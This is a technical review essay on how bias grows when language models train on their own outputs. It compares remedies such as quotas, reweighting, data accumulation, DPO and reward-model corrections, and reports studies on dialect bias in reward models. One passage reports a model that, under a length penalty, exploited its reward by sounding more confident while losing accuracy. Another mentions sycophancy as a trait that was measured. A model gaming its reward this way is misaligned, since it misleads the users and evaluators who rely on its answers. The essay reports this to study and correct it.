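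In ordinary fine-tuning, selecting examples by difficulty may have little benefit over selecting them at random. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compared five difficulty scores with random selection and found that random selection was consistently competitive and often best. But a random sample keeps the difficulty mix of the dataset it comes from. In a self-training loop, the filter has already removed many hard examples, so sampling at random from the rest preserves the imbalance.

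### Prompts the model never solves

A quota of correct responses can't be filled for a prompt if every sample fails. Wang and colleagues' scheme avoids this problem because it has no pass mark, but it would fill the quota with wrong solutions for a mathematics problem the model always fails.

More sampling helps if the success rate is low but not zero. To have a 95% chance of at least one correct response, a developer needs about 3/p samples, where p is the success rate. That is 300 samples for a success rate of 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%. A model can fail many times in a row on a problem it is able to solve. At a success rate of 0.5%, for example, 128 samples all fail about half the time.

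With a strong model, this approach can cover most prompts. When Tong and colleagues sampled more than 100 responses to each of 500 competition problems, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL solved 90% of them at least once, and it solved over 99% with enough attempts. But filling their quotas took many samples. With a limit of 2,048 samples per prompt, over 90% of prompts reached 40 correct responses, which took about 5 million samples in total. Prop2Diff needed a limit of at least 8,000 and more than 15 million samples to do as well. Tong and colleagues drew about 150 million samples in all, over 100 for each response they kept, and about 5% of prompts may still have missed their quotas.

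Some of those prompts may be faulty, with a wrong reference answer or a checker that parses the response incorrectly. Guo and colleagues found rare cases where their program rejected a correct answer because π was written in a different format. Extra samples for faulty prompts are wasted or, worse, include a response that matches a wrong reference answer.

Ding and colleagues gave the model a hint on problems it solved less than half the time. The hint could be the correct answer, a full human-written solution (a "rationale"), a larger model's feedback on a failed attempt, or the first steps of the human solution, with more steps added after each failure. The model then trained on its own successful responses with the hint removed. The table compares the hints with extra sampling. Coverage is the percentage of training problems with at least one correct response, and accuracy is the average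 percentage on three benchmarks.

| Method | Samples, Llama2-7B | Coverage, Llama2-7B | Accuracy, Llama2-7B | Coverage, Llama3-8B | Accuracy, Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 samples | 0.24 million | 52.6 | 21.5 | 68.6 | 36.9 |
| Up to 64 on hard problems | 1.11 million | 77.1 | 23.7 | 86.4 | 38.2 |
| Up to 128 on hard problems | 1.67 million | 80.7 | 23.8 | 88.7 | 37.6 |
| Answer as hint | 0.37 million | 99.0 | 23.4 | 98.5 | 38.7 |
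| Full solution as hint | 0.34 million | 99.9 | 24.3 | 99.8 | 39.1 |
| Feedback on failed attempt | 0.36 million | 96.3 | 25.0 | 97.3 | 39.3 |
| First steps as hint | 0.38 million | 82.0 | 25.9 | 90.2 | 41.6 |

Going from 64 to 128 samples added only 3.6 points of coverage for Llama2-7B, because the remaining problems were the ones it was least likely to solve on another attempt. Adding hints raised coverage to nearly all the problems with far fewer samples, but higher coverage didn't reliably lead to better learning. For both Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, the first-steps hint had the lowest coverage of the four hints but the highest accuracy. For DeepSeekMath-7B, feedback did slightly better.

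This is probably because a model can use a strong hint without working out the problem. Given a full human-written solution, the model tended to leave out some of its reasoning steps. A program that checks only the final answer accepts such a response. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their training data may contain correct answers with poor reasoning, which could limit improvement.

Hints also use information that a self-training loop may lack. A developer who checks the model's answers already has the correct ones, but the other three hints depend on a human-written solution. One of these, feedback, also requires a stronger model. The correct answer alone was the least effective hint for three of the four models.

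*Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the known answer to recover correct responses from failed ones. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B gave no correct response in ten samples to more than 500 of about 8,300 medical exam questions. The method searches failed responses for a step that already states the right answer, cuts the response there and asks the model to conclude. This recovers attempts in which the model found the answer but then abandoned it. If no failed response reached the right answer, the method skips the question. Guo and colleagues' guided resampling has a stricter limit, because it starts from a response that was correct to the end.

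Wrong responses may have some training value. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, generate responses that took deliberately different approaches to each problem. Training it on incorrect responses of this kind worked better than training it on ordinary samples from a 235-billion-parameter model. Their tests covered competitive programming and predicting the next chapter of a story. If the result holds more widely, a developer could include never-solved prompts in the training data, provided the failed attempts differ enough in approach. Ordinary repeated sampling doesn't supply that variety, because it tends to return the approaches the model already produces most often.

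## How rebalancing compared with other remedies

Wang and colleagues compared reweighting with four other remedies on one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Three were the simpler selection rules: vanilla rejection sampling, top per prompt and top overall. The fourth, accumulation, doesn't choose among responses.

In the news task, reweighting led to the lowest preference bias in both the incremental and retraining loops. In the preference task, it came second to accumulation, which did almost as well as training on real data. The paper plots these results as curves without printed values, and Wang and colleagues left the output files out of their code repository, so the order of the methods is clear but not how far apart they are.

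Each right-lean score has a standard error of about 0.015, so two methods whose scores differ by 0.02 could easily rank in the opposite order in a second run.

Wang and colleagues also plotted text quality for the news task, but in their discussion they ranked the methods only by bias. A good quality score would be weak evidence because the detector of incoherent text used to measure quality also supplies the fluency part of the reward. Ranking by reward therefore favors text that scores well on the quality test. Accuracy on MMLU, which they reported for the uncorrected loop, would be a more independent check.

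### What the comparison can't separate

The methods differ in several ways, which the table below compares for the last generation of the news task, where r = 0.22. The figures follow from the published settings, assuming that r falls in equal steps.

| Method | Share of training examples from left-leaning articles | Training examples | Continuations sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 22% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
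| Vanilla rejection sampling | 22% | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Top per prompt | 22% | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Top overall | Depends on the rewards | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Accumulation | 31% | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Reweighting | 58.5% | 5,000 | 23,300 |

The most important gap is that no run used the quota without the ranking. Top per prompt used ranking without a quota, and reweighting used both. Reweighting may therefore have done better only because it trained on far more left-leaning articles. A run that filled the same quota with randomly chosen continuations would show whether the ranking adds anything. If it doesn't, a developer could skip the reward and the reference texts it needs.

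The constant-ratio runs with Llama2-7B don't fill this gap. Bias still grew when the left-leaning share was held at 40%, but reweighting raises that share well above half.

Reweighting also draws six or seven candidates for each left-leaning article, while the other methods draw four, so part of its advantage could come from the extra sampling. The effect is probably modest, because reweighting uses most of the extra candidates to fill the quota and selects more strictly than the other methods only early in the schedule. Generating about 23,000 continuations with every method would show how much the extra sampling matters.

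The comparison with vanilla rejection sampling is the hardest to interpret because that method both picks at random among passing continuations and scores them differently. The political part of its score comes from the same classifier that later measures bias, and its fluency test accepts mild gibberish. Using that classifier should have helped it, so reweighting's better result is somewhat impressive. But if all four parts of the score count equally, a continuation can fail on political leaning and still pass because of the other three. This result doesn't show whether ranking works better than choosing at random among acceptable responses.

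Wang and colleagues did not try reweighting on mathematics, and their repository gives mitigation commands only for the news and preference tasks. Their mathematics experiment therefore provides no evidence that the scheme reduces disparate bias. The similarity test would be unreliable in mathematics because a wrong solution can closely resemble a correct one. The difficulty-based schemes check the answer instead.

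### A quota without a reward

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) tested a correction closer to the missing run, but on image classifiers and image generators. Their approach, which they call algorithmic reparation, aims to redress past discrimination, if necessary by giving a marginalised group more than an equal share. Wang and colleagues' quota can also exceed half, but they use the original human text as the standard in their reward, whereas advocates of algorithmic reparation question whether the original data is a fair standard.

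In the simpler set-up, an image generator trained on the original data produces new pictures. One model labels the pictures, and another identifies each picture's sensitive group. The first classifier, C_0, learns from those labels. Each later classifier, C_i, learns from labels assigned by C_(i−1), so mistakes pass down the chain. In other set-ups, the generators also form a chain, each training on its predecessor's pictures.

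Wyllie and colleagues also simulate users leaving. Let D be the original dataset and h_i the real examples available to classifier i. Then

h_i = Sample(D; C_(i−1))

They run the previous classifier on held-out data, count how often each combination of group and predicted label occurs, and use those frequencies as quotas for drawing h_i from D. If the classifier often gives one group a negative label, most of that group's examples in the next classifier's training data will have negative labels. The model's behavior therefore changes the data, unlike in Wang and colleagues' main experiments, where r follows a fixed schedule.

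The correction, STAR ("stratified algorithmic reparation"), samples training data by category to counter this drift. In every generation, it uses the group annotations to assemble training batches that represent people with different combinations of identities. It changes which examples the model learns from without using a reward to rank them.

The datasets included CelebA and FairFace, two collections of face photographs. On CelebA, when generators and classifiers both learned from their predecessors, accuracy fell by 15% and the minoritised group disappeared. Wyllie and colleagues found that STAR could reduce the unequal effects on different groups. This suggests that choosing a balanced mix can help without any ranking, but it doesn't show how a language model would respond. A developer can balance every combination of group and label for a classifier because it picks from a short list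 of labels, but there is no such list for an essay or a news article.

Balanced batches also require generating many more pictures when a category is rare. Suppose a batch of 64 pictures must contain 16 from each of four categories, and the rarest category makes up 5% of the generator's output. The generator must produce about 16/0.05 = 320 pictures on average to get 16 from that category. At 1%, it must produce 1,600, and if it no longer produces that category at all, the batch can't be filled. The method also needs a group annotation for every candidate picture, and errors in those annotations distort the balance.

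### Keeping the earlier data

Accumulation needs no reward or group labels, but the training set grows with each generation. By the last news generation, the model trains on four times as many examples as under the other methods. The comparison with reweighting therefore does not control for the amount of training or sampling.

In the news task, accumulation slowed the rise in bias and the loss of text quality. It did not bring the bias score below its starting value or match the runs with human text. With Llama2-7B, accumulating generated data did not reduce bias in the incremental loop. Accumulation also slowed both the fall in mathematical ability and the narrowing of the accuracy gap.

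Accumulating data across generations did best in the preference task, probably because that task's schedule ends with no creative prompts, so a quota has no new creative examples to select. If r falls in equal steps, the accumulated set in the last generation still contains 1,200 creative examples out of 12,000. Wang and colleagues did not test reweighting the new data while keeping the old.

An earlier experiment by a different team had produced more favorable results for accumulation. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote a new version of every article, predicting 64 tokens at a time, and the team trained the next model on those versions. They repeated this for ten generations.

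Without a remedy, the share of right-leaning articles rose from 53.7% in the first fine-tuned model to 67.6% at generation 6, then levelled off. An even split across the three categories would have been 33%. GPT-2 already produced few left-leaning articles before any fine-tuning, when 46.8% were right-leaning and 47.9% centrist.

Wang, Wu and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Overfitting: train for 25 passes instead of five and remove a penalty on large parameters, so that the model copies its data more closely.
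- Preservation: include a random 10% of the real articles in every round.
- Accumulation: keep every earlier dataset, including all the real articles.

The use of overfitting as a remedy is based on Taori and Hashimoto's argument that a model adds little new bias if it reproduces its training data faithfully. Overfitting reduced bias in early generations but not in later ones, and it made the text less coherent. Preservation and accumulation protected text quality and also lowered bias.

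The two teams therefore disagree about whether accumulation can lower bias or only slow its growth, probably largely because they kept different data. The GPT-2 experiment started with a balanced dataset, so the old articles pulled the model towards balance. Wang and colleagues started with a dataset that was 60% right-leaning, so keeping it could hardly pull the score back to neutral. In 2024, Wang, Wu and colleagues warned that both methods might fail when the original data was biased.

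A revised version of their work supports that explanation. When they repeated the experiment starting with only centrist articles, preservation no longer prevented bias from growing. In the published version, *Bias Amplification* (2025), Wang, Wu and colleagues emphasise that bias can grow even when a remedy prevents the loss of quality. According to a summary also titled *Bias Amplification*, from Holistic AI, where several of the researchers work, none of the three remedies stopped the growth. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 result for balanced data, unless it refers to the experiments as a whole.

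Even with balanced data, human text makes up a shrinking share of the training set as synthetic data accumulates. In the GPT-2 experiment, it fell from half of the training data for generation 1 to one eleventh for generation 10. The rest came from models that might already have drifted.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also looked for individual neurons whose weight changes correlated with changes in bias or text quality. In the 2024 version, they found 553 for bias but only one for quality, and concluded that bias and loss of quality have different causes. The correlations don't establish this, since a noisier measure of quality would also yield fewer significant neurons. The results of the remedies better support the practical warning that a developer can keep the text coherent without controlling its political lean.

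### Adding another model's responses

A developer with no more human text could dilute the model's own output with text from another model. Wang and colleagues tried this on the news task, with 3,000 right-leaning and 2,000 left-leaning prompts in every generation. In one version, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered half of each group's prompts and the larger Llama3.1-8B answered the other half. They also tried a ratio of 0.2. These are the right-lean scores:

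| Ratio | Loop | M_0 | M_1 | M_2 | M_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Incremental | 0.6163 | 0.6802 | 0.6921 | 0.7176 |
| 0.5 | Retraining | 0.6163 | 0.6847 | 0.6899 | 0.6956 |
| 0.2 | Incremental | 0.6048 | 0.6987 | 0.6897 | 0.6737 |
| 0.2 | Retraining | 0.6048 | 0.6802 | 0.6871 | 0.6817 |

The caption defines the ratio both as the share of self-generated data and as the share from the other model. These definitions agree at 0.5, but at 0.2 the model wrote either a fifth or four-fifths of its training data, which would support opposite conclusions about dilution. Wang and colleagues' discussion fits the first definition, since they conclude from the lower ratio that less self-generated data means less growth in bias.

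The scores also fit that reading. In Hardt's idealised loop, a model that generates a fifth of its own training data moves 80% of the way to the outside source in the first generation and nearly all the way by the second. The scores at 0.2 jump immediately and then stay roughly level. If the other model supplied only a fifth of the data, the scores should change more slowly.

On this account, the second model stabilizes the loop somewhat but doesn't make it neutral. The scores at 0.2 ended about 0.07 above where they started, although Wang and colleagues describe bias as no longer increasing. The result is also hard to compare with the uncorrected loop, because the mix of prompts stayed constant here and r fell there. Text quality declined in all four runs, from about 2.3 to 2.1.

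Other developers' models may in turn be learning from this one. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) extends the analysis of Ferbach and colleagues to several models that train on one another's outputs. Wang and colleagues used Llama3.1-8B as an outside source, so their result doesn't cover feedback between models.

### Training on preferences

All the remedies so far use ordinary fine-tuning. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) instead uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

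−log σ( β[ log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference model, σ is the logistic function and β is a positive constant. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of y⁺ relative to y⁻, compared with the reference model.

Wang and colleagues built the pairs using text quality alone, with no rule about political leaning. The table shows the right-lean scores and text quality:

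| Loop | Bias, M_0 | Bias, M_1 | Bias, M_2 | Bias, M_3 | Quality, M_0 | Quality, M_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ratio, reused prompts | 0.6307 | 0.6606 | 0.6756 | 0.6456 | 2.282 | 2.564 |
| Falling ratio, incremental | 0.6307 | 0.6309 | 0.6311 | 0.6129 | 2.282 | 2.497 |
| Falling ratio, retraining | 0.6307 | 0.6391 | 0.6287 | 0.6247 | 2.282 | 2.436 |

Bias did not grow in either falling-ratio run. The final decreases, 0.018 and 0.006, are small enough to be due to chance, so it is safer to call the scores flat than to conclude that DPO reduced bias. Quality dipped in the first generation but finished higher than it began, while in the fine-tuning loops it fell. DPO, like reweighting, was evaluated with the same measure that guided its training.

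Wang and colleagues suggest that repeated comparisons make both biased and incoherent text less likely. But the pairs don't necessarily penalize bias, because they favor a fluent continuation with a strong slant over a clumsy neutral one. A simpler explanation is that both responses in a pair continue the same article. If fluent and clumsy continuations lean the same way on average, their slant cancels out in the comparison and doesn't push the model to change its lean, even when most of the articles are right-leaning. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of every response in the dataset, so the slant doesn't cancel out.

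That protection depends on what the preferences reward. If people or a reward model prefer one group's style, every round favors it again. *iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent*, a LessWrong post on whether repeated training strengthens a model's traits, found that training loops do not generally do so. The concern was most justified for repeated preference training, although the tests used only 12 prompts per trait. The cleanest defence was to return to the initial model between rounds, but this would also stop a provider from building on earlier improvements. In Wang and colleagues' DPO runs, restarting made little difference, with the retraining loop ending at 0.6247 and the incremental loop at 0.6129.

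## What balanced numbers leave uncorrected

A quota sets how many training examples each group supplies, but the content of those examples can still change from one generation to the next. The change may also follow a trait the developer never balanced.

### Drift inside a balanced dataset

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin started with 27,752 human-written biographies, the same number for each of 28 occupations. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on these, had it write new biographies, and trained it on the new text for five rounds. The occupations stayed balanced throughout.

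The researchers then tested the model on human-written biographies it had not seen. For each one, it had to choose between the person's real occupation and a related one, such as nurse and physician. The gender gap for an occupation c is

EO_c = accuracy on men's biographies − accuracy on women's biographies

and the overall score is the root mean square of the 28 gaps, in percentage points.

They generated biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography, so it wrote about half of the text. In few-shot generation, it saw three human examples from an occupation and wrote a new biography. This table shows the overall gap after each round:

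| Training text | Loop | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded | Incremental | 13.18 | 15.84 | 15.37 | 15.90 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| Few-shot | Incremental | 13.18 | 16.36 | 18.82 | 15.64 | 13.93 | 13.45 |
| Seeded | Retraining | 13.18 | 17.51 | 17.40 | 14.15 | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| Few-shot | Retraining | 13.18 | 16.39 | 16.44 | 18.15 | 19.66 | 18.90 |
| Human only | Incremental | 13.18 | 12.57 | 11.31 | 12.44 | 12.57 | – |

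The scores fluctuate, and each setting was run once. Still, all 20 scores after training on generated text are above the starting value, and all four after further training on human text are below it.

In the seeded incremental run, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, improved from 16.07 to 10.55 while the gap grew. That improvement means little, because the researchers measured perplexity on each round's own training data, and generated text tends to be easier to predict. Accuracy on MMLU had already fallen from 42.1% to 33.8% by the time the gap peaked, which conflicts with their claim that fairness worsens before general ability does. In the human-only run, MMLU accuracy fell almost as far, to 34.6%, but the gap didn't widen, so a loss of general ability doesn't by itself produce this bias.

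In the few-shot incremental run, as in the uncorrected mathematics loop, the gap narrowed while the model got worse. The gap shrank almost to its starting value after the second round, but accuracy on the occupation test fell from 80.1% at the start to 71.7%, and MMLU accuracy ended at 24.6%, about chance.

Restarting each round from an earlier checkpoint reduced the final gap for seeded text only slightly, from 19.38 to 17.92. For few-shot text, the run with restarts ended with a larger gap than the run without them, perhaps because it lost less of its ability.

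Balancing the occupations could not prevent this drift, because a quota on occupation fixes only the first factor in

p(occupation, gender) = p(occupation) · p(gender | occupation)

About 93% of the dietitians and 91% of the nurses in the test data were women, and about 90% of the rappers were men. Balancing the number of dietitians and rappers does not change those proportions. In the seeded incremental run, the model recognised female nurses better than male ones, and the gap grew from 9 to 43 points. For attorneys, where the only other answer available was "paralegal", the gap favoured men and grew from 21 to 49 points.

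The researchers did not test whether a gender quota would have helped, but it might have missed part of the problem. The opening of a biography usually reveals whether its subject is a man or a woman, so the mix of genders probably changed little in the seeded runs. If so, the drift was mostly in what the model wrote about men and women, which counting biographies by gender would not reveal.

### When the reward undervalues a group's responses

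If the reward gives lower scores to the way a group writes, ranking inside a quota will select that group's least typical responses.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues found this kind of preference in 17 reward models (*Rejected Dialects*, 2025). They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and translated the prompts and responses from mainstream American English into African American Language using rules checked by speakers. For prompts in African American Language, every model scored responses in mainstream English higher on average than the same responses in African American Language.

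The models were also less accurate on the translated text, choosing the better response 4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. One model correctly chose a refusal as the better response to "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but chose the response that revealed the PIN when the question omitted "is".

The translations are a weakness because student speakers rated the output of one of the two rule sets only moderately natural. On human-written pairs, mostly tweets, the results were mixed, and slightly more reward models favored African American Language than mainstream English. But those texts had no prompts, so they are a poor match for what reward models usually score.

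In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) changed only the dialect of the prompt and kept the answer the same. Eight of ten reward models gave significantly different scores, but the effects were small and their direction depended on the task. On average, the models gave higher scores when algorithm problems were in the mainstream dialect and when planning problems were in the African American dialect.

The two findings affect a quota differently. If a prompt's dialect adds the same amount b(x) to the score of every candidate, the ranking within that prompt doesn't change:

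R(x, y₁) + b(x) > R(x, y₂) + b(x) exactly when R(x, y₁) > R(x, y₂)

A shift that changes the scores of all responses to a prompt equally matters only if the developer pools responses to different prompts or sets a minimum score. A penalty on the dialect of the response doesn't cancel out when candidates for the same prompt are compared, because it differs between them.

Suppose the model answers a group's prompts in the group's dialect half the time, and those responses receive rewards half a standard deviation lower on average. If the rewards are normally distributed and the developer keeps the best of four candidates, the dialect's share of the group's training data falls from 50% to 37%. If each new model reproduces its training data exactly, the share falls to 26% and then 17% in the next two generations, even though the group's quota is filled each time.

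Wang and colleagues' rule-based reward may have the same weakness. Its fluency detector treats broken grammar as mild gibberish, so it could penalise a dialect's normal grammar. The test of similarity to human text might not offset that penalty. Elle found an average similarity of 0.92 between tweets in African American English and their mainstream rewrites, using a common type of text-comparison model. A continuation that kept the content but dropped the dialect would easily pass a threshold of 0.5, and might then rank first for fluency.

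Rewards can also favor a group's opinions. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven reward models score the possible answers to 493 survey questions, then compared the scores with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Some models matched people more closely overall than others, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched tended to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The scores best matched the answers of people from the American South and people with less formal education. Prompting the models to take a particular group's perspective did not correct the bias.

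A developer therefore can't assume that a different reward model will favor different people, though choosing a more accurate one may help somewhat. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found statistically significant unfairness between groups in every reward model it tested, but the best-performing models tended to be fairer.

### Correcting the reward

If a reward has a known bias, the obvious remedy is to subtract it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that this can make a model exploit a different bias. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with a penalty on long responses:

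R′(x, y) = R(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens)/100

The responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. In runs with λ = 0, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only multiple-choice accuracy would have missed the damage.

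The shift happens because a reward model relies on several imperfect signs of quality, which tend to occur together. If added length stops raising the score, sounding confident becomes an easier way to raise it.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or makes the model worse. This is because the harm appears only in the newly trained model's responses, which differ from those in the test set. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend examining the outputs that result from selecting responses or training with the corrected reward, and measuring biases other than the one the correction targets.

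Their experiments concern style, so they don't show that correcting a dialect penalty would have the same effect. But self-training is particularly vulnerable to the same problem, because each generation of the model produces a new distribution of responses. A correction tested on the first model's outputs may not work on the fourth model's.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit the reward model directly. Many reward models compute a score as w·h, where h is the model's internal representation of a response and w is a list of weights. The method finds a direction C in that representation that varies with an attribute such as length, then reduces the weights along it:

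w′ = w − λ · (w·C)/(C·C) · C

With λ = 1, the reward no longer depends on that direction. For each new dataset, the method uses the responses and their scores to choose which attributes to correct, without knowing which responses people prefer.

Combining several edits raised average accuracy by 7 to 18 percentage points on three tests designed to expose bias. Liu and colleagues also used an edited reward to select responses and train two small models. Verbosity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) fell, and another model rated response quality about the same. This comes closer than a benchmark score alone to the test Lamparth and colleagues recommend.

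The method requires a list of attributes in advance and examples of the same response rewritten with more or less of each. Liu and colleagues worked with attributes of style and behavior, including length, confidence and sycophancy. Paired translations like those of Mire and colleagues could serve as the examples for a dialect, though any mistakes in the translations would carry over into the edit.

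### More responses to the same prompts

Under reweighting, the 2,925 left-leaning examples in the last generation of the news task come from only 1,100 articles, which limits the topics they cover. If one left-leaning article in a thousand covers a subject, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the 1,100 articles covers it, however many continuations the developer samples. With 2,925 different articles, the chance would be 95%.

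*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compares the value of new prompts with that of new responses for a model trained on mathematics and code. The researchers built seven datasets and fitted the equation

accuracy = a · log₂(prompts) + b · log₂(responses per prompt) + c

After putting the two inputs on a common scale, they found a = 4.831 and b = 2.635, so adding prompts had the larger effect, but adding responses also helped. In the last step, they nearly doubled the responses per prompt while keeping the number of prompts similar, and accuracy on one competition test rose from 41.3% to 49.3%.

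Seven datasets are few for fitting an equation with three unknowns, and the size of each coefficient depends on how much the datasets varied. The responses also came from a much stronger model. In a self-training loop, where the model writes its own responses, extra ones probably add less.

Training on exact copies of examples can work better than training once on a larger set of different ones. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) varied the number of different examples while holding the number of training updates constant. Each example contained a long worked solution or chain of reasoning. With Olmo3-7B, 32 passes over 1,600 examples gave an average accuracy of 39% on three reasoning tests, compared with 17% for one pass over 51,200 examples. The gains stopped once the model had memorised its training data, and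 a smaller model got worse with further repetition.

Part of the benefit came from the model learning to end its responses. After one pass, it finished only 24% of them within the length limit, compared with 89% after 32 passes. A model can learn to do this from a few hundred examples on any subject. Kopiczko and colleagues drew their smaller datasets at random from the larger one, so the mix of subjects stayed roughly the same. They did not test whether repetition preserves knowledge of rare subjects or affects bias between groups.

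*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that repeated passes over the same data weakened a model's ability to follow instructions. Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, before it was fine-tuned on a support dataset. Its score was 0.73 after two passes and 0.34 after eight. Kopiczko and colleagues, by contrast, found no more forgetting with many passes than with one pass over more data. They started from models with no instruction training, which had less of this ability to lose, so the two results may be compatible.

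Li and colleagues propose a compromise for translation models called Cooldown, which samples rare languages heavily at first so the model learns them quickly, then less often to avoid overfitting. A developer could similarly lower the disadvantaged group's quota during each round of fine-tuning, although the evidence from translation doesn't show how this would affect a self-training loop.

### Weights that lose their effect

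To avoid repetition, a developer could leave the dataset unchanged and multiply the loss on the disadvantaged group's examples, but this can stop working with enough training.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the networks favored the class with more weight. After 1,000 passes, the class weights no longer had any clear effect on how often a network labeled an image "dog". Networks trained with different class weights gave the same label to 82% of test images, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point.

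The effect fades because these networks can classify every training example correctly. Let m be the margin by which the right answer beats the wrong one. For large m, the usual loss is close to e^(−m), and a weight of c changes it to

c · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln c))

A weight of c is equivalent to reducing the margin by ln c, or about 5.5 for c = 256. This matters when margins are small. But training can keep lowering the loss by increasing all the margins, and a fixed difference of 5.5 eventually becomes negligible.

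*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of this effect. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes a loss that falls more slowly as the margin m grows, like m^(−a) for some positive a. Giving an example a weight of c then has the same effect as dividing its margin by c^(1/a), and that factor matters just as much when the margins are large. Byrd and Lipton also found that penalising large parameters preserved some of the weights' effect, though how much depended on the size of the penalty.

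When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the network kept favoring the other, even when they gave the remaining examples more weight. This supports Wang and colleagues' choice to sample new responses, which give the model different things to fit. Copying a response exactly is mathematically closer to raising its weight, so the effect of copying could fade as the effect of weighting does.

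Most fine-tuning of language models probably stops too early for this to matter. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas fine-tuning usually lasts three or four. Generating text also differs from choosing between two labels, because a passage has many reasonable continuations and a model that hasn't memorised the data must divide its probability among them.

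Group weights might have little effect if a developer trains until the model has memorised its data, as Kopiczko and colleagues suggest doing for reasoning. In their experiments, Olmo3-7B correctly predicted 84% of its training tokens after four passes and all of them after 32. None of these studies tested group weights together with heavy repetition.

Recent work on language models has found uses for loss weights. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) describes a method that weights each type of text in proportion to 1/√loss during pretraining, the first stage of training. On a dataset with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics, the method produced a weight ratio near 1:2 or 1:3 and performed about as well as a fixed ratio of 1:2. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) reports that a model forgets less of its earlier training when fine-tuning gives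 more weight to examples the model already handles well.

### Missing and overlapping group labels

A quota requires the developer to know which group each prompt belongs to. For news articles the outlet provides a label, but a message to a chatbot usually doesn't state the user's politics, dialect or gender.

A classifier can guess the group from a language model's internal state. Elle found that a simple one could tell which of two dialects a test prompt used with at least 99% accuracy for all nine models tested. Real messages are likely to be harder to classify, because people mix dialects and write briefly. Mire and colleagues warn that technology that understands African American Language better could expose its speakers to more surveillance.

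Even a fairly accurate classifier can undermine a quota when a group is small, which is when the group needs the quota more. Suppose the classifier labels 90% of prompts correctly in both groups, and the disadvantaged group sends 22% of them. Only 72% of the prompts labeled "disadvantaged" come from that group, and the rest are mislabeled prompts from the larger group. If the developer gives each label half of the training data, the disadvantaged group makes up about 37% of that data. If the group sends only 5% of the prompts, it makes up about 16%.

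People belong to many groups at once, and balancing each trait separately doesn't balance the combinations. A dataset can be half left-leaning and half by women even if all the left-leaning articles are by women. Ten yes-or-no traits have 1,024 combinations, so a dataset of 5,000 examples has fewer than five per combination on average.

The problem arises in the biographies even with only two traits, occupation and gender. The balanced training set has about 990 dietitians. If 7% are men, as in the test data, about 70 men would have to fill 495 places to give each gender half. Each man's biography would have to appear about seven times, which brings back the problem of repetition.

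Distributionally robust optimization avoids group labels by training for the worst case. In one version, the developer chooses a fraction α and minimises the average loss over the α·n examples with the highest loss, instead of over all n. Call this worst-case average L_α. For any group G that makes up at least a fraction α of the data,

average loss on G ≤ L_α

because no set of that size or larger can have a higher average loss than the worst α·n examples. The developer doesn't need to know who is in G, and the guarantee covers overlapping groups too. It could, for example, give more weight to a dialect the model predicts badly. Elle found that nine base models all predicted African American English less well than mainstream English, with an average difference equivalent to 75% higher perplexity.

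Protecting a small group this way means training on very few examples at a time. Male dietitians make up about 0.25% of the balanced biographies, so guaranteeing them protection would require α = 0.0025. The model would then learn from only about 70 biographies at a time, those with the highest loss, and these might not include any male dietitians.

High loss can also mean that an example is bad. If 5% of the data is gibberish and α is 0.2, gibberish can make up a quarter of the examples that count. Concentrating on difficult examples may also make the model lose more of its earlier abilities, and *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* recommends the opposite for this reason.

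A further limitation in a self-training loop is that the loss measures how well the model predicts text that an earlier version wrote. If that version continued left-leaning articles with right-leaning text, the next model may have a low loss on those continuations, and the method will give them little weight. The developer would need to measure the loss on some human-written text to notice that the model serves left-leaning readers badly.

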